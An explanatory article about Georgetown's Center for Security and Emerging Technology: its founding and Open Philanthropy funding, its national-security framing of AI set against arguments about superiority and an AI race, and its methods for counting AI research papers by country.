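# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and its treatment of AI as a national-security matter

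## How CSET was founded, funded and staffed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its staff study what artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology mean for national and international security, and write mainly for US officials and lawmakers. Jason Matheny, who had until recently run a research agency for the US intelligence services, founded CSET in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the center was Washington's first think tank to work only on security and emerging technology, and it soon became the largest organization in the world working on AI policy.

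Think tanks like CSET do work that officials could in principle do themselves but seldom have time for. Helen Toner, who joined at the start and now directs CSET, described this work in Wiblin and Harris's *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that also takes money from Open Philanthropy. If officials want more foreign AI researchers to stay in the country, for example, somebody has to find out how researchers move between countries, which visa conditions hold them up, and which of those conditions an agency can change without a new law. CSET would give a research fellow several months to do this. The fellow would write a long report, perhaps with a newspaper article, and then use the report as an occasion to meet the people who make the decision. Staff also answer narrower questions from particular agencies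 at short notice. Toner expected the value to come less from brilliant new ideas than from specific options that a busy official could use.

### The case for a new think tank

Before CSET, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) from 2015 to 2018. IARPA is the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that funds the development of new technology for the US intelligence agencies. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, published the year CSET launched, he recalled having to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should expect from others, usually with less data and analysis than he would have liked. CSET was meant to produce the analysis he had lacked.

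"There's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply," Matheny told The Washington Post on February 28, 2019, the day CSET was publicly announced (Anderson 2019, *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*). He argued that policymakers had become much more interested in AI over the previous four years and that existing think tanks had not kept up. As the founder, Matheny had an interest in making this case, but Toner's first months at CSET lend it some support. In June 2019 she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to look for risks in American dealings with China. The commissioners sent questions in advance, and she could take many of her answers from reports that her colleagues already had in draft.

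The founders chose to spend the first two years on AI alone. They had considered biotechnology, Toner said, but thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University was already doing excellent work there. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were candidates for later. She also said AI might become less relevant, as she thought blockchain had, and that CSET would then move on to something else.

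CSET was founded within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, the oldest school of international affairs in the United States. Its dean, Joel Hellman, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the founders were drawn mainly by the school's ties to the defense, intelligence and legislative communities, along with its networks in Asia and Europe. Toner similarly explained that a new group with no record could benefit from the credibility of a university already known in Washington, and could work from offices next to the Capitol.

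### The founding team

Matheny holds a doctorate in applied economics and worked in global health before he joined IARPA. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Each person he recruited contributed something that became a standard part of CSET's method.

Dewey Murdick brought expertise in data science. He had led science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, and before that had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security and a program manager at IARPA. His team set out to gather open data on research papers, investment, job postings and résumés. According to Toner, the idea was that intelligence agencies might have overlooked such material precisely because anyone could get it.

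William Hannas brought the Chinese language and a career in reading Chinese sources. At the Central Intelligence Agency he had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology for the Open Source Enterprise, the office that works from openly available foreign material, and he had earlier taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown. Toner herself came from Open Philanthropy, where she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI, by way of nine months in Beijing studying the Chinese AI industry. (She was frank that nine months did not make her an expert on China.)

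CSET's staff was also strong in cybersecurity and law. Ben Buchanan, who taught at the School of Foreign Service, had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon, and James Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Tessa Baker, a former consultant to federal agencies, ran operations. Matheny also hired strategy and policy staff from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, but CSET had less expertise in machine learning itself. In July 2019 it was still looking for a full-time fellow who knew the field thoroughly, and in the meantime its staff asked two outside fellows at leading AI laboratories to catch any silly mistakes.

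### What Open Philanthropy paid for, and what worried it

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, while other parts focus on global health or the treatment of animals. Open Philanthropy funds all of these areas. It classed the CSET grant, its largest up to that time, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

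Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public record of the grant. It expected that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would increasingly ask governments to act on it, and that the effects of large funding decisions or regulations would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Funding good advice for officials in advance therefore seemed worthwhile, particularly in the national-security community, which Open Philanthropy thought was too preoccupied with technological superiority. It also believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

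The grant had three goals. CSET would assess technological developments worldwide, above all in countries of interest to US policymakers. It would write papers and give briefings with practical options. It would also prepare staff, students and others for policy jobs because, as Toner told Wiblin, very few people could both follow the details of machine learning and talk to an undersecretary of defense in that person's own terms.

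Open Philanthropy published its doubts alongside its reasons:

- The benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so it might simply be too early for anyone to give officials useful advice.
- By drawing attention to AI as a security matter, CSET might bring on regulation prematurely and so do harm. Open Philanthropy thought that CSET shared its caution on this point.
- The case for the grant leaned heavily on Matheny. If he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.
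- New organizations run into difficulties that nobody has anticipated.

The funder went ahead with the grant under what it calls a "hits-based" approach, accepting that many grants will achieve little as long as a few succeed on a large scale.

Wiblin put a version of the second doubt to Toner, asking whether government might do better to stay out of AI altogether. She replied that CSET did not want to orchestrate a grand national strategy, but that agencies would take many actions on AI anyway and she hoped to make those actions better informed. This defense is reasonable, but it covers only policies that officials would have pursued without CSET's encouragement. CSET has since claimed a larger role. In the annual report for its fifth year (CSET, 2023), Murdick credited CSET's early semiconductor research with laying part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which committed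 billions of dollars to the American chip supply.

Matheny was still in charge of CSET when Open Philanthropy made a second grant in January 2021. He left for the White House that year, and by August Murdick was director. Open Philanthropy then committed far more money than it had in January, so it was evidently willing to back CSET without Matheny. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, host Jordan Schneider suggests that CSET exists only because of Matheny, since funders would not have trusted anyone else with a subject so far from their concerns at the time. He may well be right about funders in 2019.

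### Adding up the grants

Open Philanthropy's records list three grants to CSET, totaling $101.92 million. The first was the $55 million over five years. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant of $8 million for general support. The third, in August 2021, was $38.92 million over three years. It also appears in the grant list of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, as *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

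When CSET announced the August money, it reported an increase of $42 million, which brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. That total is compatible with the grant record, but the $42 million is about $3.1 million more than the August grant, and neither the announcement nor the grant record accounts for the difference. The figure also doesn't match the sum of the two 2021 grants, which is $46.92 million. Adding $42 million to the original $55 million gives only $97 million, so CSET's total has to include the January grant, gifts from other donors, or both. The itemized figures are safer to use for Open Philanthropy's own contribution.

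The form of the funding mattered as well as the amount, because general support is not tied to a list of commissioned studies. Murdick said in the announcement that it freed researchers from short-term project deliverables. He told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation. The new grant shows that the funder was satisfied, but a repeat grant from the same source is weak evidence that CSET's advice was good.

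### Size, output and directors

Matheny planned to start with about 15 people and expand to 35, a target CSET passed within three years. The figures below come from CSET's announcements and annual reports, including the *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and from interviews with its leaders. The 2025 figure comes from Toner's remark to the magazine Fast Company about leading a "50-person team", which is reproduced in CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*.

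| Year | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 15 at launch, about 30 by July | First reports in preparation at mid-year |
| 2021 (August) | More than 50, full-time | More than 120 reports since the founding |
| 2023 | 63, full-time | More than 50 reports, 50 blog posts and commentaries, and 25 translations; more than 300 briefings; 8 testimonies |
| 2024 | No figure in the annual report | More than 80 pieces of analysis, dozens of translations, hundreds of briefings |
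| 2025 | About 50 | No yearly total in the annual report |

The units change from row to row, which makes a trend hard to see. The 2021 count is cumulative, and the 80 "pieces" of 2024 may well include both long reports and short commentaries. If they do, the nearest equivalent for 2023 is a little over 100, and output fell somewhat. The staff also seems to have shrunk after 2023, although Toner's 50 is a round number from conversation. None of these counts measures influence, since briefings are counted whether or not anyone acts on them.

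In 2019 the research staff was divided into two groups, one for analysis and one for data. The 2025 annual report describes seven teams. The Applications team studies how the American and Chinese militaries adopt AI. Peer Watch follows China's acquisition of foreign technology and its pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. CyberAI, Biotech, Governance and Workforce cover the subjects in their names, and the Data team builds datasets and public tools for tracking science and supply chains. Another team, Compete, handled semiconductors and export controls in 2024 but has no entry in the 2025 report, though Data and Governance continue to work on chip supply chains.

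Murdick led CSET until September 2, 2025, when Toner became interim executive director. People outside Washington knew her mainly for her part in the failed attempt to oust Sam Altman from OpenAI, on whose board she had sat. Axios, in *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), introduced her as a leader of that attempt. She used the handover to conduct a strategic review. Cara LaPointe joined that fall as director of analysis, and in October CSET created a six-member advisory board that included Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce. The review kept the American and Chinese technology sectors at the center of CSET's work, alongside the use of AI in US national-security missions and a new project for mapping scientific research. It also called for more attention to the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems. Toner was still interim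 executive director when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. Her CSET staff profile, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director.

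## What it means to treat AI as a national-security matter

Treating AI as a national-security matter means judging it first by how it affects a state's safety and its power relative to rivals. CSET works openly within this national-security frame, and its website describes its staff as seeking to be "trusted advisors to national security policymakers". The frame determines which questions come first but not their answers, and people who start from quite different questions sometimes support the same policy.

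### One model, four questions

At least three other frames are common in arguments about AI. People who use the catastrophic-risk frame ask whether AI could kill people on a huge scale or escape human control, whichever country built it. Those who use the present-harms frame are mainly concerned with what AI already does to people, such as when hiring software trained on biased records rejects qualified women. Those who use the economic-competitiveness frame start by asking which country's companies will profit from selling AI products. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described nearly the same division, with factions concerned about far-future dangers, current problems such as deepfakes, business revenue and national security.

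The release of a powerful open-weight model illustrates the differences. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer can't recall it afterward.

| Frame | First question about the release | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Does the model help a rival's armed forces or spies, or show that a rival is catching up? | Export controls, bans on official devices |
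| Catastrophic risk | Could someone use it to build a biological weapon, now that nobody can withdraw it? | Safety tests before release, limits on the most capable models |
| Present harms | Whom do its biased or false answers hurt, and who has to answer for that? | Audits, liability, civil-rights law |
| Economic competitiveness | Whose model will the world's software developers build on? | Support for domestic open models and data centers |

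When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, much of the American reaction treated it as a national-security matter. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". In the Hudson Institute paper *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, Turkel blamed loopholes in US export law for China's progress and noted that New York State had banned DeepSeek from government devices. IFP, a think tank concerned with technological progress, puts more emphasis on competitiveness. It wants the government to support American leadership in open-source AI, though its proposals also include quick security testing of models.

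CSET's researchers treated the release as more than a threat. According to CSET's account of its work in 2025, one team studied how open-weight models can spur research and how much foreign developers had gained on the leading American ones. Another team discussed such models as a source of Chinese soft power. William Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang complained in The Diplomat that DeepSeek had led Westerners to overlook other Chinese approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI). These security questions don't all point toward the same policy on open weights.

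### Danzig's distinction between superiority and security

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made the best-known argument against equating a state's safety with its technological lead. He wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and addressed it to the national-security community. Danzig accepts that the US military has good reasons to seek superiority over all potential adversaries, but argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security" and that pursuing superiority can damage security.

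Danzig argues that superiority protects a country mainly through deterrence, since a rival that expects to lose is less likely to attack. But deterrence works by influencing people's intentions, so it doesn't prevent accidents. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. As more complex and opaque systems come into use, they interact in ways their designers didn't foresee. He therefore expects progress toward superiority to increase the risk that the United States will lose control of what it creates.

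Danzig foresees loss of control through accidents, sabotage and what he calls emergent effects, meaning properties of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) recounts his example, the outbreak of the First World War, when railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization together pressured each government to strike before the other side was ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no because nobody could rewrite the mobilization plans in time. Cyber weapons may create similar pressure. Each depends on particular flaws in the enemy's software, so a commander who sees the enemy patching them has to use the weapon before it stops working.

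Danzig also doubted the usual assurance that a human will make the final decision. An operator's veto provides little protection if everything the operator knows comes from the same machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile, the human operator didn't override it in time, and both crewmen died. The Army ordered the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit switched it back on after misunderstanding an order, and an American pilot was killed.

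Danzig saw no way to eliminate these risks. He recommended planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, designing systems that fail safely, and working with opponents on reporting systems, contingency plans and treaties. His report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, who later founded CSET, used at IARPA before starting new programs. The checklist applies something like Danzig's distinction, with questions about how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence might misread the program.

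### Testing the funder's argument

Open Philanthropy cited *Technology Roulette* in its explanation of the first CSET grant, and it had also paid for outreach about the report. Its case for funding a security think tank rests on four premises:

1. Officials in national security and foreign policy are often too focused on technological superiority.
2. Superiority doesn't prevent accidents or arms races, and the single-minded pursuit of it could make both much worse.
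3. Officials who understood these dangers would reduce them.
4. An institute that security officials trust can give them that understanding.

There is plenty of evidence that officials fixate on superiority, much of it from after the grant. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 advised Congress to start a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose title includes "Winning the Race". Under President Biden, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had already set the goal of as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. But these slogans don't describe everything officials do. Matheny's checklist came from inside the intelligence community, and the Biden administration required AI companies to hand over the results of safety tests. The premise that officials fixate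 on superiority is therefore right about the overall emphasis, though it would be wrong about many individual officials.

Danzig's logic about accidents is hard to fault, since no lead over China would have stopped the Patriot system from misreading a friendly aircraft. The claim about arms races needs more care. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI was far too small to count as a traditional arms race. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that the danger lies in the perception of a race, because countries that believe they are racing may rush to deploy unsafe systems. A more recent essay collection, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly discusses how hype affects which weapons states test and field.

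It is less clear that pursuing superiority makes matters worse overall, since a country far ahead has time to slow down and test. Ben Buchanan, a founding CSET fellow who later advised the Biden White House on AI, defended the chip controls partly on this ground in the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said the best defense of a lead is that "it buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets no credit for having had it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would defeat its own purpose, but that a country can seek general technological advantage without entering one. The damage therefore depends on how a country pursues its lead and what it does with it. Open Philanthropy's phrase "single-minded pursuit" is compatible with this view.

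The Biden White House is the closest thing to a test of whether informed officials lower AI risk. Buchanan and several colleagues arrived in 2021 already convinced that AI would matter greatly, and they acted on both sides of Danzig's distinction. They helped create the AI Safety Institute and used the Defense Production Act to obtain companies' test results, which one chief executive said took about one employee-day per year. They also pushed through the chip controls, which Buchanan wanted to be more aggressive. So informed officials did take steps against accidents and misuse, though President Trump later repealed one of the main ones, the reporting requirement. The same knowledge also helped them pursue superiority more effectively. Informing officials therefore lowers risk only if they also care about reducing it. Open Philanthropy seems to have recognized this, since it wrote of policymakers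 who internalize the concern.

CSET quickly gained access to officials. A report on its first three years includes CSET's own list of invitations to brief the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the intelligence community, the State Department and the office that administers export controls, among others. In 2020, CSET published recommendations for the next administration, which it presented as a way to secure "continued leadership" in AI. They were mostly about superiority, and included controls on chipmaking equipment and measures to keep America's advantage in talent. CSET has also published on accidents, so it didn't abandon the concern that motivated its funder. But an institute may win officials' trust partly by helping them with goals they already have, and a count of briefings can't show whether CSET changed those goals.

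### The AI triad

In CSET's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan summed up the components of modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." These systems work out patterns from examples, whereas older AI systems followed knowledge that people had written down. For instance, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on knowledge that grandmasters supplied.

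Buchanan used OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as his example. For data, its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of writing. The algorithm learned to predict the next word and stored what it learned in about 175 billion parameters. The computing power, or compute, came from high-performance machines that ran for days.

The division is useful to officials because each part suggests something a government can do. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, a student's summary of the paper, sets out the connections:

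- Algorithms come from people. If they matter most, a government should train researchers and attract them from abroad.
- Data must fit the task, and a billion shopping records won't train a system to find military targets. Governments can open up their own collections, such as satellite images and medical records, and can try to keep bias out of the data.
- Compute depends on hardware that few companies can make. A government can deny it to rivals through export controls, and can help universities at home to afford it.

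Buchanan thought Washington paid too much attention to data and too little to compute. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted by Majalla, he pointed out that the compute behind the largest AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. CSET's argument for controlling chip exports builds on the same emphasis on compute.

The triad has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. First, its parts can partly replace one another, as DeepSeek showed when it used more efficient algorithms to make up for limited hardware. A country that denies its rival chips also gives that rival a reason to improve its algorithms. Second, algorithms, data and compute are all inputs to capability, so the triad is better suited to comparing who has more of each than to addressing whether systems are safe to use. Buchanan's paper does warn about biased and opaque systems,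 and bias fits naturally under data. But the triad has no separate policy lever for reliability or human control, which Danzig would have ranked near the top.

### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, another CSET fellow, discussed the dangers at greater length in *The New Fire* (2022). According to IET's *Book review*, they find comparing AI to electricity too comforting, because people have made electricity cheap, safe and dependable. Their title instead compares AI to fire, which is useful but burns people who handle it carelessly.

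According to James Voorhees's *BOOK REVIEW* for The Cipher Brief, the book sorts the people who argue about AI by attitude. Evangelists see no real downside to AI if people manage it well. Warriors may see both promise and danger but insist on using AI for national security. Cassandras, named after the Trojan prophetess, predict disaster. These attitudes only partly match the four frames. Warriors use the national-security frame, but a Cassandra could be warning about biased software, autonomous weapons or human extinction.

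Evangelists and warriors clashed over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Many evangelists distrusted the military, and Google faced opposition for taking part. Warriors and Cassandras disagree mostly about weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Cassandras believe nobody can manage the risks, while warriors think militaries can. Warriors also argue that China is less troubled by moral objections and will gain an advantage if it builds such weapons and the United States doesn't.

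Ringquist (2024), in a review of *The New Fire* for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, observed that Buchanan and Imbrie simply assume autocracies will have fewer qualms about letting machines kill. If they are wrong, there is more room for the agreements with opponents that Danzig wanted. Buchanan and Imbrie do believe that people's choices shape the course of technology, and those choices include how officials talk about rivals.

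### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh raised this objection in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), about a year before CSET opened. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of claiming that one is under way. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They asked what researchers could do about these dangers and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

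In international relations, securitization theory, which Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed with colleagues in the 1990s, holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with standing presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. Leaders can then take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. On this view, an institute's description of AI as a security matter may itself help to justify such measures.

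Securitization usually gives governments more power, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents officials and AI companies in the United States using the race with China as an argument for less regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He calls the US-China race for global dominance the most dangerous fiction, arguing that it began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he argues, and the strongest versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He says the race to AGI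 that does exist is mainly between American companies.

One reply is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's declared ambition to lead in AI. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, argues that the competition is first-past-the-post for the United States and China, though not for other states. CSET's Peer Watch team has reported that China is pursuing AGI aggressively by several routes. This is awkward for ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument but doesn't refute it, because a country can want AGI without organizing its policy around getting there before the United States.

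Others doubt that softer language would change what armies do. An article in Defense One (2018) argued that no major military was likely to accept limits on technologies so strategic and fast-moving, and that any agreement would be difficult to verify. It recommended looking for practical ways to reduce risk instead. Danzig could have agreed with much of this, since common contingency plans don't require anyone to disarm.

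Another reply is that treating AI as a national-security matter can also support regulation. In 2025, three CSET analysts argued in The Hill against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, warning that it would hurt American innovation and could endanger national security. But that same year, CSET named its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". CSET has arguably used the language of winning while resisting some of the conclusions others draw from it.

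There is good evidence that talk of an AI race affects arguments in Washington, but much weaker evidence that it changes decisions in Beijing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. The talk and the rivalry have grown together, so it is hard to tell how much either has contributed to the other.

### The frame in 2026

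CSET's current research covers both how to gain an advantage from AI and some of Danzig's concerns. A September 2026 job advertisement, CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, describes research on how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively. The same research area covers human judgment and control over military systems. CSET has also taken up AI that automates AI research, which people worried about catastrophe have discussed for years. It held a closed workshop on the subject in the summer of 2025, and said that insiders discussed the possibility constantly but policymakers hardly discussed it at all.

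Concern about dangerous AI can also become an argument for acting against rivals. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes denying adversaries advanced AI, preparing the country for AI-enabled threats, and developing tools to track foreign projects with dangerous capabilities and potentially disable them. Danzig had a similar worry about other countries' technology but concluded that the United States had to help its opponents avoid accidents.

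Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hosted *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026), inviting Buchanan to discuss what the security framing clarifies, what it obscures, and whether "race" is the right word. His ChinaTalk interview, published the same month, suggests where he finds the frame most useful. He thinks a core job of government is to manage rare but extreme risks that nobody else has an incentive to address, such as bioterrorism, where federal agencies have expertise that AI companies lack. He disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other companies. He also divides the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and adopting them for national security. To illustrate the importance of adoption, he pointed out that the British and French invented the tank but Germany worked out how to use it.

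He was less sure about matters outside national security. He expected jobs and child safety to become issues in the 2028 presidential race, but said he had no developed thoughts on AI companions, and he thought many questions about AI's effect on social life were for society, not the federal government, to answer. Writers who put present harms first would recognize this pattern. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes the focus on catastrophic risk, arguing that attention to hypothetical systems leaves workers and people under algorithmic surveillance with inadequate protection.

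The Biden administration's record also gives the complaint some force against the national-security frame. In a December 2024 conversation published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Buchanan called the administration's AI policies consistent with one another. He credited Alondra Nelson and her team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he said set out an aspiration for where society should go with AI. But the blueprint was a nonbinding white paper, as his interviewer pointed out, while the chip controls were law.

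## Measuring AI with data on papers, patents, investment and companies

Arguments about an AI race depend on claims about who is ahead. In what it calls data-driven work, CSET tries to check such claims against large collections of records, mostly research papers, patents, investment deals and company profiles. Analysts have to make many small decisions to get a number from these records. For example, the answer to "who leads in AI research?" changes with how they find the papers, which ones they classify as AI, and how they divide credit between countries.

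### Building one corpus from several databases

No single database holds all the world's research, so CSET's data team combines several into its Merged Academic Corpus. The team also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's free public data platform, whose *Documentation* puts the corpus at over 280 million articles from five sources: The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and arXiv, where scientists post papers, often before peer review.

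The same paper may appear in all five, so the team next removes duplicates. Software strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It treats two records as one article if they match on at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. One match is enough if the year or the authors' last names also agree. Another rule catches nearly identical text from the same year. The software leaves out records whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, because generic records produced many false matches. The team chose these rules by testing variants on pairs of records that people had checked.

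CSET's corpus misses many Chinese papers, which makes China's research output look smaller than it is. In 2023 the corpus still included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a Chinese database, but CSET and many other organizations outside China have since lost access to sources of Chinese journals. CSET also dropped the commercial database Web of Science in 2025, which removed roughly 7% of the corpus's publications. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, that loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

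### Deciding which papers are about AI

Experts don't agree on what counts as AI. The publisher Elsevier asked outside specialists for a common set of keywords to define the field, but they couldn't agree on one. CSET began with its own list of 100 terms, such as "neural network" and "speech recognition", and counted any paper with at least one of them in its title or abstract.

*Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) uses arXiv's subject tags to identify AI research instead of a written definition. Authors choose the tags when they post a paper on arXiv, and editors review them. The CSET team counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, or robotics. About 107,000 of the 1.06 million papers posted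 from 2010 through 2019 qualified. The team trained a classifier on 80% of the papers and kept the rest for evaluation and testing. SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific text, converted each title and abstract into numbers, and the classifier learned which patterns went with the AI tags. It could then label papers from other databases that lacked these tags.

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Suppose 100 papers in a pile of 1,000 are about AI, and a classifier flags 90 papers, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is the share of flagged papers that are about AI, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. Its recall is the share of all the AI papers that it found, 72 out of 100, or 72%. A classifier that flagged the whole pile would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about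 76% here.

CSET has since replaced the 2020 model. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) describes the successor, which uses SPECTER, a language model trained using citations between papers. By then the number of arXiv papers with AI tags had grown by 130%, which gave the new model more training data. All the scores below come from tests on arXiv papers, though the 2023 model had a newer test set.

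| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's keyword list | 76% | 43% | 55% |
| CSET's adaptation of Elsevier's method | 74% | 49% | 59% |
| SciBERT classifier (2020) | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| SPECTER classifier (2023) | 89% | 87% | 88% |

The keyword list missed more than half of the AI papers. It did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote the list, and steadily worse on older ones, because researchers' vocabulary changes quickly.

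These scores are harder to trust outside arXiv. Dunham and colleagues had no labeled papers from Web of Science, so they could only check whether the results looked plausible. Reassuringly, the model for the artificial intelligence tag flagged 96% of articles in the Journal of AI Research and about 1% of those in mineralogy. But AI papers made up 16% of the 2023 test set, whereas the 2023 classifier flagged under 4% of the papers that Schoeberl and colleagues drew from the merged corpus. Where AI papers are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the papers a classifier flags. Precision in the full corpus is therefore probably below 89%, although mineralogy papers are much easier to reject than statistics papers.

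Schoeberl and colleagues also tried four methods of finding AI papers in the same 72 million publications. Together the methods found about five million papers, but only 595,000 appeared in all four sets of results. The share with an American author was 13% or 14% with every method, while the share with a Chinese author ranged from 35% to 44% and was highest with keywords.

CSET now runs separate SPECTER models for AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics. They work only on papers with an English title or abstract. The data team has also experimented with general-purpose language models. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) explored whether GPT models could replace expert annotators.

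AI safety research is harder to identify. Observatory staff labeled 2,806 papers by hand, and other CSET researchers independently relabeled 256 of them. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Given that level of agreement, CSET's safety classifier did about as well as could be expected, with 73% precision and 80% recall.

### Grouping papers by citation

CSET also groups papers that cite one another heavily into research clusters. This doesn't require naming topics in advance, so the clusters can help analysts notice a new line of work before it has a settled name.

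In the 2023 comparison, a cluster counted as AI if most of its classifiable papers did. This method can include a Korean or Portuguese paper that the English classifier can't process, if the paper belongs to an AI cluster. But it excludes an AI paper in a mainly medical cluster, and it may include a paper on another subject that falls in an AI cluster.

CSET has since rebuilt the clusters. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its cluster data, the current set has about 91,000 clusters, which group papers by similarities in their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. CSET's *Our Research* says the new clusters are more cohesive.

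### From papers to a ranking

CSET assigns papers to countries by where their authors worked at the time of publication, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts toward the United States. Software matches the many spellings of an institution's name to a public registry, but 28% of the distinct organizations in the corpus still have no country. In the 2023 comparison, 18% of the AI papers that the classifier found had no known country, more than the 14% with an author at an American institution. Even if all the papers with no known country were American, China would still have been ahead, 38% to 32%.

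Many papers have authors in several countries. CSET's country figures use whole counting, which credits one paper to every country with at least one author (Our World in Data, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The alternative, fractional counting, divides the paper among its authors. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives the United States four-sixths of a paper and the other two one-sixth each.

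The two methods give different results for 2025. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* used whole counting and found Chinese authors on roughly twice as many AI papers as American authors. Hung used fractional counting and found a ratio of three to one. Both used OpenAlex data but defined AI papers differently, so the counting method may explain only part of the gap. Whole counting should produce the lower ratio, because a paper by Americans and Chinese together adds one to both totals, which is a larger proportional increase for the country with the smaller total.

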